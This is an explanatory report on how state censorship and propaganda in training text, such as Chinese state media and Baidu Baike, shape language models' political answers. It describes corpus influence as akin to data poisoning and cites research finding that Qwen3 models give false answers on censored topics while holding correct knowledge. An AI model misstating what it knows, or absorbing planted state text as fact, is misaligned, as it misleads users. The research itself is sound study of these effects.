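# How state-shaped text corpora transmit political values into language models

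## Two ways a state can shape what a model says

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model learns to predict from a corpus, a body of text that the developer gathers mostly from the internet, and governments have shaped much of what is there. They publish news, write scripts for newspapers to print, censor what citizens write and block foreign websites. A government can also directly order the companies that build models to restrict what the models say. Either method may produce a chatbot whose answers suit the government, and a user who sees a single answer usually cannot tell what shaped it.

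The idea that censorship reaches AI through training text goes back at least to *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), which compared language tools trained on a censored Chinese encyclopedia with tools trained on an uncensored one. Most of the evidence since then has also come from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, provides the largest body of it, with six studies.

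### From corpus to chatbot

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field for policymakers, describes the stages in which developers build a model. They first collect text and remove duplicates and some harmful material. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may answer or it may continue with a list of similar questions, since web pages contain both.

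Post-training turns the base model into something a person can talk to. The developer trains it to imitate examples of good answers, then has people or programs grade its own answers and strengthens the tendencies that produced the high-scoring ones. This stage needs less computing and a lot of human labour. The developer usually decides at this stage how the model should respond to a request for a bomb recipe, or to a question about a massacre that a government would like people to forget. Finally, the developer may wrap the model in other software, such as a filter that blocks certain questions or answers without changing the model itself.

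A pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to read in full. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, notes that web-scale collections are hard to curate, and that how developers curate them greatly affects what the finished system can do and tends to do.

### Why repetition matters

Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences that begin "The parliament of Norland is", Norland being an invented country. Fifty of them continue with "independent" and fifty with "powerless". The simplest possible language model would just count:

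probability of a word = times the phrase continues with that word ÷ times the phrase occurs

The model gives each word a 50% probability. Norland's information ministry then sends a script to the newspapers, and 200 more sentences ending in "independent" appear online. The counts are now 250 and 50, so the probability of "independent" rises to 83%. Nobody has changed the model's design or instructed it about parliaments.

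Real models generalise as well as count, but counts of words and phrases predict much of their output. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 pretraining snapshots of models with three different designs, the largest nearly a thousand times the size of the smallest. Up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to English words was explained by how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. As training went on, the predictions tracked the frequencies of longer and longer phrases. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, had already built prediction rules from phrase counts alone. The rules picked the same most likely next word as the model in 79%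 of cases on simple stories and 68% on Wikipedia.

Neither study concerns politics, and predicting one word is very different from answering a question about a government. Still, the role of similarity in meaning suggests that a script may have an effect even if it doesn't match a user's question word for word, though the evidence for that role is only correlational.

### Adding text, removing text, weakening rivals

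The Norland ministry added text. Waight and colleagues use the term "state-coordinated media" for news that the Chinese state scripted or selected, whichever outlet ran it. Such news is free, which makes it attractive to anyone who collects web pages in bulk. State-owned outlets have escaped much of the financial pressure on the press in democracies, which may be why they often have no paywall. Meanwhile, the *New York Times* and others are suing to keep AI companies from using their articles without payment. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot and words its key ideas the same way each time, in a language that has little other text in the corpus and few speakers outside the country.

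Governments also add text that is harder to recognise. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, points to bots and hired commentators who imitate ordinary users. A developer who wants to leave out propaganda can exclude a list of official websites, but has no such list of these accounts. Removing duplicate pages should help against word-for-word copies, but less so when each newspaper trims the script a little and prints it among its own material.

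Removing text can change the ratio as much as adding it. Suppose the Norland ministry issues no script, but its censors delete 40 of the 50 sentences ending in "powerless". The counts are now 50 and 10, which is again 5 to 1. Forty deletions have the same effect on the ratio as 200 additions, so we can't tell from the ratio which occurred. If the ministry does both, the odds become 250 to 10, or 25 to 1.

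Much removal works by preventing text from being written. Yang and Roberts list self-censorship, brought on by laws and intimidation, alongside the deletion of individual messages. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a short companion piece to the *Nature* article, Waight and colleagues give the example of a country that forbids local media to criticise the government, so that training text from that country also contains less criticism. Removal, unlike addition, can also take a fact away altogether. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, write that decades of censorship have left certain information, such as material on protests, largely absent from Chinese digital text. A model cannot learn about an event from a corpus that never mentions it, though it may still learn about it from text in another language.

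A state can block its residents from reading pages on foreign servers, even though it cannot delete them. China blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia on and off after the site began in 2001, and has blocked it completely since May 2015. Yang and Roberts cite an estimate that the 2015 block alone reduced the site's traffic by about 3 million page views a day. In *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, Zhang and Zhu (2011) studied how an earlier block affected contributors who were outside its reach and could still edit as before. These contributors cut their contributions by 42.8% on average, which Zhang and Zhu explain by arguing that people write partly for the company of others, much of which had gone. Little Chinese writing from outside the mainland was available to replace the lost text, since by Yang's figures more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China.

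A government can influence a model in these ways without having AI in mind. China was blocking Wikipedia years before chatbots learned from it. Waight and colleagues compare the mechanism to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in order to change a model, but they think the influence so far has been unintentional. They worry that governments will now start influencing models on purpose.

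The influence also crosses borders. A developer in California who collects Chinese web pages also collects the results of Chinese censorship, whether or not Chinese regulators have any authority over that developer. Yang and Roberts (2023) made this argument in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, before most of the measurements existed.

### Restricting the developer

The more direct way is to regulate AI companies, as China's rules for AI services do, so that they have to make their models comply through post-training, filters or both. This influence depends on jurisdiction. It extends abroad mainly when foreign companies build products on a restricted model, which Pan and Xu raise as a possibility.

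Developers also steer their models for reasons of their own. Waight and colleagues cite two American cases. xAI acknowledged that a change to its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic, and Google suspended its Gemini model's pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. Tracing a slant to the developer is therefore not enough to trace it to a government. Pan and Xu say their own comparison of Chinese and foreign models does not establish that regulation caused the differences.

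### What "political values" means

Here, a model's "values" are measurable patterns of favourability, framing and omission in its answers. Research in this field does not depend on the model believing anything. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test of political leanings, treats the label "left-leaning" as a personification of a system that mirrors patterns in human language. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study of real conversations with Claude, defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence an answer, and judges it from the answers alone.

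Favourability is how positively an answer treats a government, its leaders or its institutions. Researchers usually compare two kinds of answer by showing one of each to a person, or to another language model acting as a judge, and asking which is more favourable to the government. If the two kinds are equally favourable, each should win about half the time. Because the measure is relative, it does not show how favourable a fair answer would be, and the more favourable answer may sometimes be the more accurate one.

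Framing is the choice of facts, words and emphasis by which an answer favours a side without refusing to answer. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) measure emphasis by recording the share of an answer's words given to each argument, which side comes first, and whether the answer asserts an argument or raises it only to dismiss it. A 200-word answer that spends 120 words on one side and 30 on the other scores 60% and 15%, even if every sentence in it is true. They put 28 contested questions to eight models, three of them made in China, and all eight leaned libertarian on social questions and left on economic ones. Because such leans are normal, a study can connect one with a state only by finding a difference that the state's activity would explain better than anything else.

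Omission is harder to measure because someone has to decide what an answer should have contained. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) prompted 14 models to describe political figures and used the models' combined answers as the standard. If enough of the models mention a crime or an achievement, a model that leaves it out is counted as omitting it. This method is practical, but it can't detect an omission that all the models share, which is what a censored corpus used by every developer would produce.

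Refusals are much easier to count than omissions made through selective framing, and some research covers only refusals. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), for example, covers explicit refusals and excludes such omissions. This is a reasonable way to study restrictions by developers, but it would miss most of the ways a corpus can influence what a model says.

### What each route predicts

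If the two routes worked separately, they would leave different traces.

| Where to look | Influence through the corpus | Restriction by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Slant or gap already present | Neither appears until post-training |
| Language of the question | Strongest in the language of the controlled media | Much the same in every language |
| Typical answer | Fluent but slanted | Refusal, stock phrase or approved line |
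| Knowledge | Missing or thin | Present but withheld |

The last row has a clear example on the developer's side. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba often give false answers about censored topics but occasionally give correct ones, so the models must contain the correct information.

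In practice the rows overlap, and an answer that changes with the language of the question is probably the easiest sign to misread. Post-training uses examples in particular languages, so it too can affect each language differently. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of seven models. The post-trained version of Mistral, a French model, favoured France when asked in French and disfavoured it when asked in English. Bladon and Bent think the French questions brought out a preference that post-training had created. The evidence is suggestive at best, since their test got almost no usable answers from Mistral's base version. A developer can also remove the difference between languages, for instance by having the system translate every question before answering it. Waight and colleagues point out that the underlying influence would remain.

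Base models are not a perfect control either. Bladon and Bent suspected that one model released as a "base" had already been trained on some instruction data, and reported it separately. They also acknowledge that a base model may look neutral on a multiple-choice test because the test fails to reveal a leaning. A state can make this row of the table even harder to interpret by regulating both stages. China's rules cover training data as well as answers, and a developer who complies by cleaning the corpus before pretraining will produce a base model that lacks the forbidden knowledge, which the table lists as a sign of the other route.

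The form of an answer can mislead readers about whether training text or post-training shaped it. Censored training text can teach a model to avoid a subject, as Noels and colleagues note, and post-training can teach it to give a smooth official answer instead of refusing. The people who grade answers during post-training have also long read the same news as everyone else, and Pan and Xu mention in a note that a state's influence on how people communicate can also enter a model through this human feedback.

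Researchers can partly separate the two influences by studying models built outside the state's jurisdiction, where its rules do not bind developers. Studying systems with no post-training separates them further. If two such systems differ only in their training text, any difference in their output must come from that text.

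## Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia: the same method trained on two encyclopedias

Yang and Roberts (2021) ran the first direct test of this kind. They compared two sets of word embeddings, one trained on Chinese Wikipedia and the other on Baidu Baike. Word embeddings are an older and much simpler language tool than a chatbot. Baidu Baike is an encyclopedia owned by the Chinese search company Baidu, which has to follow Chinese censorship law. Another research team had already trained both sets with the same method and settings, so the text was the main difference between them.

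### Two sets of rules

Chinese Wikipedia's contributors have voted down proposals to censor the site in return for access to the mainland, so the blocking described in the last section continued. *Who's the Boss?* (2013), a study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, counted roughly 700,000 articles on Chinese Wikipedia and over 5 million on Baidu Baike. People in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the diaspora did most of the reading and editing on Chinese Wikipedia. Blocking may explain only part of the gap in article counts, and Citizen Lab thought Baidu's dominance of Chinese search might explain more of it.

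Baidu Baike requires contributors to register under their real names and reviews their edits before publishing them. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) notes that it also requires citations from Chinese state media on sensitive pages, such as those about national leaders and political events. If only a foreign newspaper has reported something, a contributor has no acceptable source for adding it to these pages. Because Baidu also knows the contributor's real name and reviews the edit, many people will presumably not try, and the information stays out without Baidu having to delete it.

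Baidu Baike appeals to developers because of its size. A program needs many examples of a word to learn how people use it, and the larger encyclopedia has more examples of nearly every word. Its lead has probably grown, since by 2025 it claimed more than 30 million entries, according to the Wikipedia article *Baidu Baike*. A developer who picks it for purely technical reasons still gets text that the site's rules have shaped.

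### Measuring what a word is close to

A word embedding is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that represents one word. The training program starts with random lists and adjusts them until words used in similar contexts have similar lists. "Doctor" and "nurse" get similar lists because both appear near "hospital" and "patient". Developers used ready-made embeddings as the first layer of other programs, such as search tools and classifiers, so that they did not have to train those programs on the language from scratch.

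We can treat each list as an arrow and measure how nearly two arrows point the same way. This is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching numbers. The similarity is 1 for arrows pointing the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Yang and Roberts wanted to know whether a political word was closer to positive or to negative words. For a target word t, a set of positive words A and a set of negative words B, the association score is

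s(t, A, B) = mean of cos(t, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(t, b) over all b in B

A score above zero means the word is closer to the positive set. The numbers below illustrate the calculation for the word "election". They are invented, and real sets contain many more words.

| Trained on | stable | prosperous | chaotic | dangerous | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 |
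| Baidu Baike | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05 |

The score also uses only distances between words within each set of embeddings, which can be compared across the two sets. The vectors for "election" can't be compared directly because the two sets start from different random numbers.

A single word is a noisy measure, so Yang and Roberts grouped target words into categories such as democracy, freedom and the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The effect size for a category is

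effect size = (mean score in Baidu Baike − mean score in Wikipedia) ÷ standard deviation of all the scores

If the words in a category average 0.01 in Baidu Baike and 0.05 in Wikipedia, and the standard deviation is 0.08 (again invented), the effect size is −0.5. A negative effect size means that Baidu Baike associates the category with less favorable words than Wikipedia does. Because the difference in averages is divided by the standard deviation of both encyclopedias' scores combined, the effect size always falls between −2 and 2.

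### Democracy, the Party and freedom

Yang and Roberts ran the test with two lists, each containing positive and negative words. One came from Chinese propaganda, which praises stability and warns of chaos. The other contained general words of approval and disapproval.

| Category | Effect size, propaganda words | Effect size, general words |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| CCP | 1.05 | 1.39 |
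| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |

The results for democracy and the CCP are robust, since both lists give differences in the same direction and of similar size. "Democracy" is nearer to "stability" in the embeddings trained on Chinese Wikipedia and nearer to "chaos" in those trained on Baidu Baike. The difference between the two sets of embeddings is more than twice as large for the CCP as for democracy.

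The result for freedom is less clear. Baidu Baike looks considerably more negative than Wikipedia with the first list and no different with the second. Perhaps it links freedom to disorder without otherwise describing it negatively, which would fit a government that counts freedom among its official values but objects to particular uses of it. Or the result may just be fragile. Either way, a study that used only one list would have found either a clear difference or none, depending on the list.

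Yang and Roberts also looked at embeddings trained on *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, as a benchmark for openly official text. These broadly differed from Wikipedia's in the same direction as Baidu Baike's did. A newspaper is written quite differently from an encyclopedia, so this is evidence against the gap coming from a quirk of Baidu Baike's style. But *People's Daily* and Baidu Baike are both mainland publications, so the gap could still reflect differences between mainland Chinese and the Chinese of Taiwan and Hong Kong.

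### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

To test whether these word associations carry over into practical applications, Yang and Roberts trained programs to label the tone of news headlines. They used about 5,000 labelled headlines for training and 12,628 others for testing. The programs learned from the same headlines but started from different embeddings.

With so few training headlines, many words in the test will be new to the classifier, and for these it depends on the embeddings. Suppose "election" appeared in no training headline but "chaos" appeared in several negative ones. If the embeddings put "election" near "chaos", the classifier will tend to mark a headline about an election as negative.

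The two classifiers were almost equally accurate overall, but their errors leaned in different political directions. The classifier built on Baidu Baike labeled headlines about the CCP, surveillance and social control more positively than the one built on Wikipedia did, and labeled headlines about democracy, elections and freedom less positively.

In a hypothetical case, two classifiers each label 1,000 headlines and get 100 wrong. The first makes all its mistakes by labeling good news about elections as bad, and the second by labeling good news about policing as bad. A company comparing them on accuracy would have no reason to prefer either, since both score 90%. If the one using Baidu Baike embeddings scored a point higher because its embeddings covered more words, the company would choose it. Yang and Roberts found the slant only because they sorted the errors by subject.

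### Dissidents and the problem of missing text

The result for one category, dissidents, was unexpected. Although Baidu Baike is censored, its embeddings did not associate dissidents with more negative words than the embeddings from Chinese Wikipedia did. Yang and Roberts attribute this to missing text. Chinese censors mostly keep dissidents out of print and spend less effort on attacking them, so Baidu Baike has few sentences about them of any kind.

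An embedding can only summarise the sentences in which a word occurs. If a name appears only a few times, in lists or in a bare account of someone's career, its vector will be poorly estimated and may look neutral or even pleasant. If it appears less often than a minimum set by the developer, it gets no vector and is left out of the test. The association score is therefore more reliable for subjects the state often discusses than for those it has censored most thoroughly. A score near zero could mean balanced coverage or almost no coverage.

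The absence is also hard to measure directly. Citizen Lab looked up 5,143 keywords, many of them known to be sensitive, on Chinese Wikipedia, Baidu Baike and a third encyclopedia, Hudong. It treated missing articles, unusually short articles and articles locked against editing as possible signs of censorship. The entry on the artist and government critic Ai Weiwei had over 20,000 characters on Wikipedia and 2,000 on Baidu Baike, even though the Baidu Baike articles in the sample were longer on average (12,679 characters against 8,174).

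The gap is striking, but Citizen Lab was careful about what it proved. Readers outside the mainland may have been more interested in Ai. Wikipedia also locks articles, usually to stop vandalism, though it publishes a list of them, and Citizen Lab could find no such list for the Chinese sites. Even when text is missing because someone suppressed it, that could have been a government office, the company or a cautious volunteer. A model trained on the site sees the same text in each case, but working out how much of its slant comes from the state requires knowing who was responsible.

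### What else differs between the sites

The design holds the training method fixed and changes the whole encyclopedia, and the two encyclopedias differ in much besides censorship. Volunteers write Chinese Wikipedia, while a company runs Baidu Baike for profit. The two cover different subjects, use different regional vocabulary and contain very different amounts of text. Even without censorship, Taiwanese contributors may write more warmly about elections than mainlanders would. Yang and Roberts measured the combined effect of all these differences. The pattern fits censorship and propaganda well, particularly the large gap over the CCP, but the test can't show how much of the gap would remain if Baidu dropped its rules.

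Some of the differences would make the measured gap too small. Citizen Lab reported long-standing accusations that Baidu Baike copied articles from Wikipedia, and copied articles make the two sets of embeddings more similar. Chinese Wikipedia is also subject to political pressure. Fast Company Middle East reported that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, banned seven editors after an investigation found veteran contributors coordinating to push a pro-Beijing viewpoint and threatening other volunteers. Because Wikipedia has leanings of its own, the effect sizes measure only the distance between the two sites, not how far either is from an unbiased corpus.

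The 2021 result comes from an older technology, word embeddings, which give each word a single vector whatever sentence it is in. "Democracy" therefore gets the same numbers in "socialist democracy" and "Western-style democracy". Embeddings also record which words appear near each other, but not who did what to whom, so a corpus full of sentences about the Party ending chaos could push "Party" towards "chaos". Modern models build a new representation of each word from the words before it, and they then go through post-training, which embeddings do not. This makes the 2021 result easier to trace to the text, but a weak guide to how a chatbot will answer.

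### Encyclopedias and newer models

Ahmed and colleagues used the same two encyclopedias to study chatbots. They trained a classifier to distinguish 587,819 Baidu Baike articles from Chinese Wikipedia articles, then used it to test which encyclopedia a model's answers resembled. The classifier was right 99.98% of the time on encyclopedia articles held back from training, but it could have achieved this by recognising each site's house style. So they also tested it on news, where it labelled 93% of articles from Chinese state media as censored and 87% of articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored. This shows that the classifier had learned more than encyclopedia formatting, though it may have learned to recognise mainland writing in general as well as censored writing.

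They then gave seven American models from 2024 prompts of the form "Tell me about [subject]", in both the simplified characters used on the mainland and the traditional ones used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. On sensitive subjects, the classifier marked answers from four of the seven (GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2) as censored significantly more often when they were in simplified characters. For the two Claude models, it marked a substantial share of the traditional answers as censored but almost none of the simplified ones.

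Random nouns with no political content served as a control, but they also make the results harder to interpret. Llama 3.2 showed a significant difference on these nouns too, so censorship probably doesn't fully explain its result. When Ahmed and colleagues wrote the requests in English and asked for answers in one script or the other, three models showed the expected difference on sensitive subjects and four showed a difference on random nouns. They point out that the evidence across all their measures was much stronger for sensitive subjects than for the control, but acknowledge that not knowing the models' training data limits any claim about causes. The encyclopedia classifier alone provides fairly weak evidence that censorship affects the models' answers.

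To get closer to the 2021 design with newer models, a researcher has to choose the training text. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) did this in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, using Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. They further trained models on one or the other, using 52,304 articles from each, matched to cover the same subjects. Each model then argued politics with simulated users for five turns, and other models judged whether it accepted or challenged what the users said.

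Before the extra training, the models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. The choice of corpus could largely erase that difference or reverse it. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four models as judges to compare 1,394 pairs of articles on members of government. They rated Grokipedia as favouring economically right-wing politicians and Wikipedia as favouring socially liberal ones. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia the less neutral. No state wrote either encyclopedia, so the training experiment is not evidence about censorship. But it shows that the basic effect carries over from word embeddings to modern chat models, and matching the articles removes one of the main objections to the comparison with Baidu Baike.

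### Ruwiki

Ruwiki, a Russian encyclopedia launched in 2023 by a former director of Wikimedia Russia, may be the best material for a proper replication. It began as a copy of Russian Wikipedia, and its editors then altered the copy to conform to Russian law. Durante, Zhuravskaya and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Anatomy of Censorship and Propaganda* that researchers normally can't see what a censor has removed. In this case the original is still online, so anyone can compare the two line by line.

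*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan et al., 2025) compares 1.9 million Russian Wikipedia articles with their Ruwiki versions a few months after Ruwiki's launch. Ruwiki's editors had changed only 1.75% of the articles, but those articles drew about 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views. About 44% of the content changes reassigned territory or concerned sanctions or the wording used for the invasion of Ukraine. The editors added links to Russian government sites and removed links to Ukrainian and EU ones. They also worked roughly office hours and edited little at weekends, which is unusual for volunteers.

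*The Anatomy of Censorship and Propaganda* (Zhuravskaya, Matter and colleagues, 2026), a fuller version of Durante's project, found that twenty months after the launch, 27% of articles had changed at least somewhat, 2.8% had been heavily edited and only 0.14% had been deleted. It used Wikipedia's own changes over the same period as a benchmark, since any two copies of an encyclopedia diverge over time. The editors evidently preferred rewriting to deleting, and they rewrote articles well beyond politics, including ones on family life, law and psychology. In coverage of the war, *Modeling Linguistic Imprints of War Propaganda in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb, 2026) describes euphemisms replacing direct words and Russian place names replacing Ukrainian ones.

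A model trained on Ruwiki would therefore learn from plenty of text on sensitive subjects, so the association score is better suited to measuring Ruwiki's changes than Baidu Baike's omission of dissidents. Removing duplicates, a routine step in cleaning a corpus, might even concentrate those changes. If a developer already has Russian Wikipedia, this step will discard the pages that Ruwiki copied untouched and keep the ones its editors rewrote most.

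These studies compare the texts but don't train models on them, although Trokhymovych and colleagues note that Ruwiki's founder has announced a plan to do so. The Russian company Yandex has added its model YandexGPT to the site, but journalists at Meduza (2025) found that its answers were vague and contradictory, and that it would still recommend tools for getting around website blocks. Their test can't show what the encyclopedia contributed, because there was no matching version built on Wikipedia. *RuWikiBench* (Grigor'ev and Chernyshev, 2025) uses Ruwiki to evaluate how well language models can reproduce encyclopedia articles. This is harmless on most subjects, but on the rewritten pages a model could score better by matching the official version.

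In January 2026, Baidu launched BaiduWiki in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Japanese, with 1 million entries that AI agents had translated from Baidu Baike, according to Hiru News. If developers collect those pages, text written under Baidu Baike's rules will enter their corpora in languages where few people would think to look for it.

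## How much state media is in the web text used for training

The two encyclopedias in the last section are a tiny part of the text a modern model learns from. Most of the text comes from web crawls, which are collections of automatically downloaded pages. Common Crawl, one of the main sources of training text, held more than 250 billion pages by February 2024. State media can enter a crawl through the outlets' own websites or through other sites that copy from them, and each route needs its own method of counting. Waight and colleagues searched Chinese web pages for copied text on any site. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted the pages on state outlets' own websites in 114 languages.

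### Finding the scripted articles

Waight and colleagues searched for copies of articles that came mostly from a collection of scripted news, which the central government writes and newspapers have to print. Some of the same researchers had assembled the collection for *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (2025). Newspapers don't announce which articles are scripted, so the researchers had to infer it from how the articles appeared.

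SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, a brief from a Stanford research centre on China, covers about 11 million articles that 46 party and commercial newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. The researchers looked for groups of nearly identical articles that ran on the same day in at least ten of the papers, and checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives. Newspapers everywhere also print the same agency stories by choice, but weather reports and football results rarely formed groups this large.

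Major news is harder to classify. When the central bank cuts interest rates, many editors would print the state news agency's report even without an order. The method therefore identifies articles that are probably scripted, and some of them are plain factual reports, such as one about heavy rain in May 2012.

This gave Waight and colleagues 530,694 scripted articles. They added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" and shows users approved news. Alibaba developed it, reportedly with the Party's Publicity Department. After removing duplicates and cleaning the text, the researchers had about 622,000 articles.

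SCCEI reports that between 2012 and 2019, scripts also made up about 10% of the headline articles on the homepage of Sina.com, a popular news portal. Newspapers increasingly reprinted scripts word for word, which makes the copies easier to find and gives a model more repetitions of the same phrases.

### Matching five words at a time

Waight and colleagues compared these articles with CulturaX, a public training corpus of cleaned and deduplicated text from Common Crawl. CulturaX contains 189,486,611 documents in Chinese, each a web page.

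They divided every document into overlapping five-word sequences. An eight-word sentence has four, one starting at each of its first four words. Any two Chinese documents will share many single words, but they are unlikely to share many five-word sequences unless one copied from the other or both copied from the same source.

Each document then becomes a list of counts, one for each sequence, and cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are, as it did for word embeddings. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the formula reduces to

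similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in the article × sequences on the page)

Suppose an article has 400 sequences, a web page has 1,600, and they share 160. The similarity is 160 ÷ √(400 × 1,600) = 160 ÷ 800 = 0.2. The page contains 40% of the article, and this copied text makes up 10% of the page.

A page counted as a match if its similarity to any of the articles was at least 0.2. Even a page that reprints an article in full can have a low score, because menus, advertisements and other articles on the page reduce it. The score falls below 0.2 if the page is more than 25 times as long as the article.

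Two research assistants checked the threshold by reading pairs of documents and judging whether they shared too much text for coincidence. For pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant found copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%, so most matches near the threshold are real, but some are false. The percentages were higher for pairs with higher scores.

### What matched, and on which sites

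More than 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the search term. For pages about football or the weather, the rate was close to the overall rate. State-coordinated wording therefore makes up a much larger share of the text a model would learn from about the Party leadership than of Chinese web text as a whole.

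The choice of search terms may account for some of this concentration. To find pages about the Party's plenums, Waight and colleagues required pages to contain all three of the Chinese terms for "Communist Party", "Central Committee" and "plenary session". Anyone who uses all three is fairly likely to be quoting an official text. This explanation applies less to other search terms, such as Xi Jinping's name.

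Only 12.2% of the matched pages were on a known government or news website, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese pages in the corpus. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, since the list of 3,383 news websites was incomplete. The ten sites with the most matches include Xinhua, the main state news agency, and the central government's own site, but also a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The owners of the last three may have copied news to attract visitors. Together, the ten sites account for only about 21,000 matches. The rest are spread very widely, although some pages had no usable address and could not be assigned to a site.

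Most of the matched pages are not reprints of an article. When the research assistants compared each page's subject with that of the matching article, they most often answered that the page had no single subject, usually because it collected unrelated items. Waight and colleagues think that some of the matches come from crawled newspapers that carry scripts, but that more probably come from the spread of standard official wording across the Chinese internet. For example, a local office may describe its annual meeting in the same phrases as a national script without having copied it.

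The 1.64% therefore measures how far the state's wording has spread. It does not mean that the data contains 3.1 million copies of propaganda articles. But a model that learns from repeated phrases is affected by the wording wherever it appears.

The figure also omits most of what state media publish. Waight and colleagues repeated the search with 7.2 million Xinhua web articles and nearly 90,000 transcripts from state television's evening news, using a 5% sample of the corpus. The match rates were consistently higher, including for football and weather, because these outlets cover a wide range of topics. The rates were again highest for politically sensitive terms.

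### Comparison with Wikipedia

To give a sense of scale, Waight and colleagues compare the matches with Chinese Wikipedia, whose pages make up 0.0402% of the Chinese documents:

1.64 ÷ 0.0402 ≈ 41

There are about 41 times as many matched pages as Wikipedia pages. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because it counts copied state text on any site but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia. Deduplication may also have removed some Wikipedia pages and kept copies of them from other sites.

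A search for copies of 745,640 Wikipedia articles, using the same 0.2 threshold, matched 0.13% of the corpus. State-coordinated matches were therefore about 12 times as common as Wikipedia matches. This is the fairer comparison because the method is the same and the two sets of articles are similar in size.

The matches also outnumber pages from all of Baidu's sites, including Baidu Baike, by about 16 to 1. A given model's training data may be a different mixture, because developers often add Wikipedia to their web text separately.

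Pages on Chinese government and court websites make up 1.65% of the Chinese documents, which happens to be almost the same as the share of matches. Few of the matches were on government sites, so the two groups are mostly different pages and together probably make up around 3% of the Chinese text.

### Testing models whose training text is secret

CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the corpora behind their models. Waight and colleagues instead tested whether five of these companies' models could complete passages of state text. A model that has encountered a passage many times in training will sometimes reproduce the rest when given the beginning. The main test had four steps:

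1. They used a statistical model to pick 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from the rest of CulturaX, and about as many that best identified ordinary pages.
2. They gave the model the first ten words of a phrase and had it continue with whatever it considered most probable.
3. They trimmed the continuation to the length of the real ending and counted how many characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives the normalised edit distance, which runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones.
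4. They counted the phrase as memorised if the distance was below 0.4, and left out phrases that the model refused to complete.

In an English example, if the real ending is "of the new era" and the model writes "of a new era", turning "the" into "a" takes one replacement and two deletions. The longer text has 14 characters including spaces, so the distance is 3 ÷ 14, or about 0.21, and the phrase counts as memorised.

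The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases. One such phrase begins with guidance from Xi Jinping Thought, and a model correctly supplied the slogans that follow, including the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds". The models memorised state phrases at least as often as ordinary ones, some of which are extremely common on Chinese websites, such as the disclaimer that a site has reprinted an article to spread information and does not endorse it. With a stricter limit of 0.2, which the English example would just fail, the models still reproduced state phrases at about half the original rate.

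Slogans might simply be easy to guess. If only one ending is possible, a model could supply it from a general knowledge of Chinese without having learned from state media. To test this, Waight and colleagues looked up how each opening continued in a sample of about 9.5 million CulturaX documents and calculated its entropy:

H = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the share of cases with a particular ending, and the sum covers all the endings found. Entropy is zero when the ending is always the same and rises as the endings vary more. The state phrases were harder to guess. Only 6.47% had an entropy of zero, compared with 44% of the ordinary phrases.

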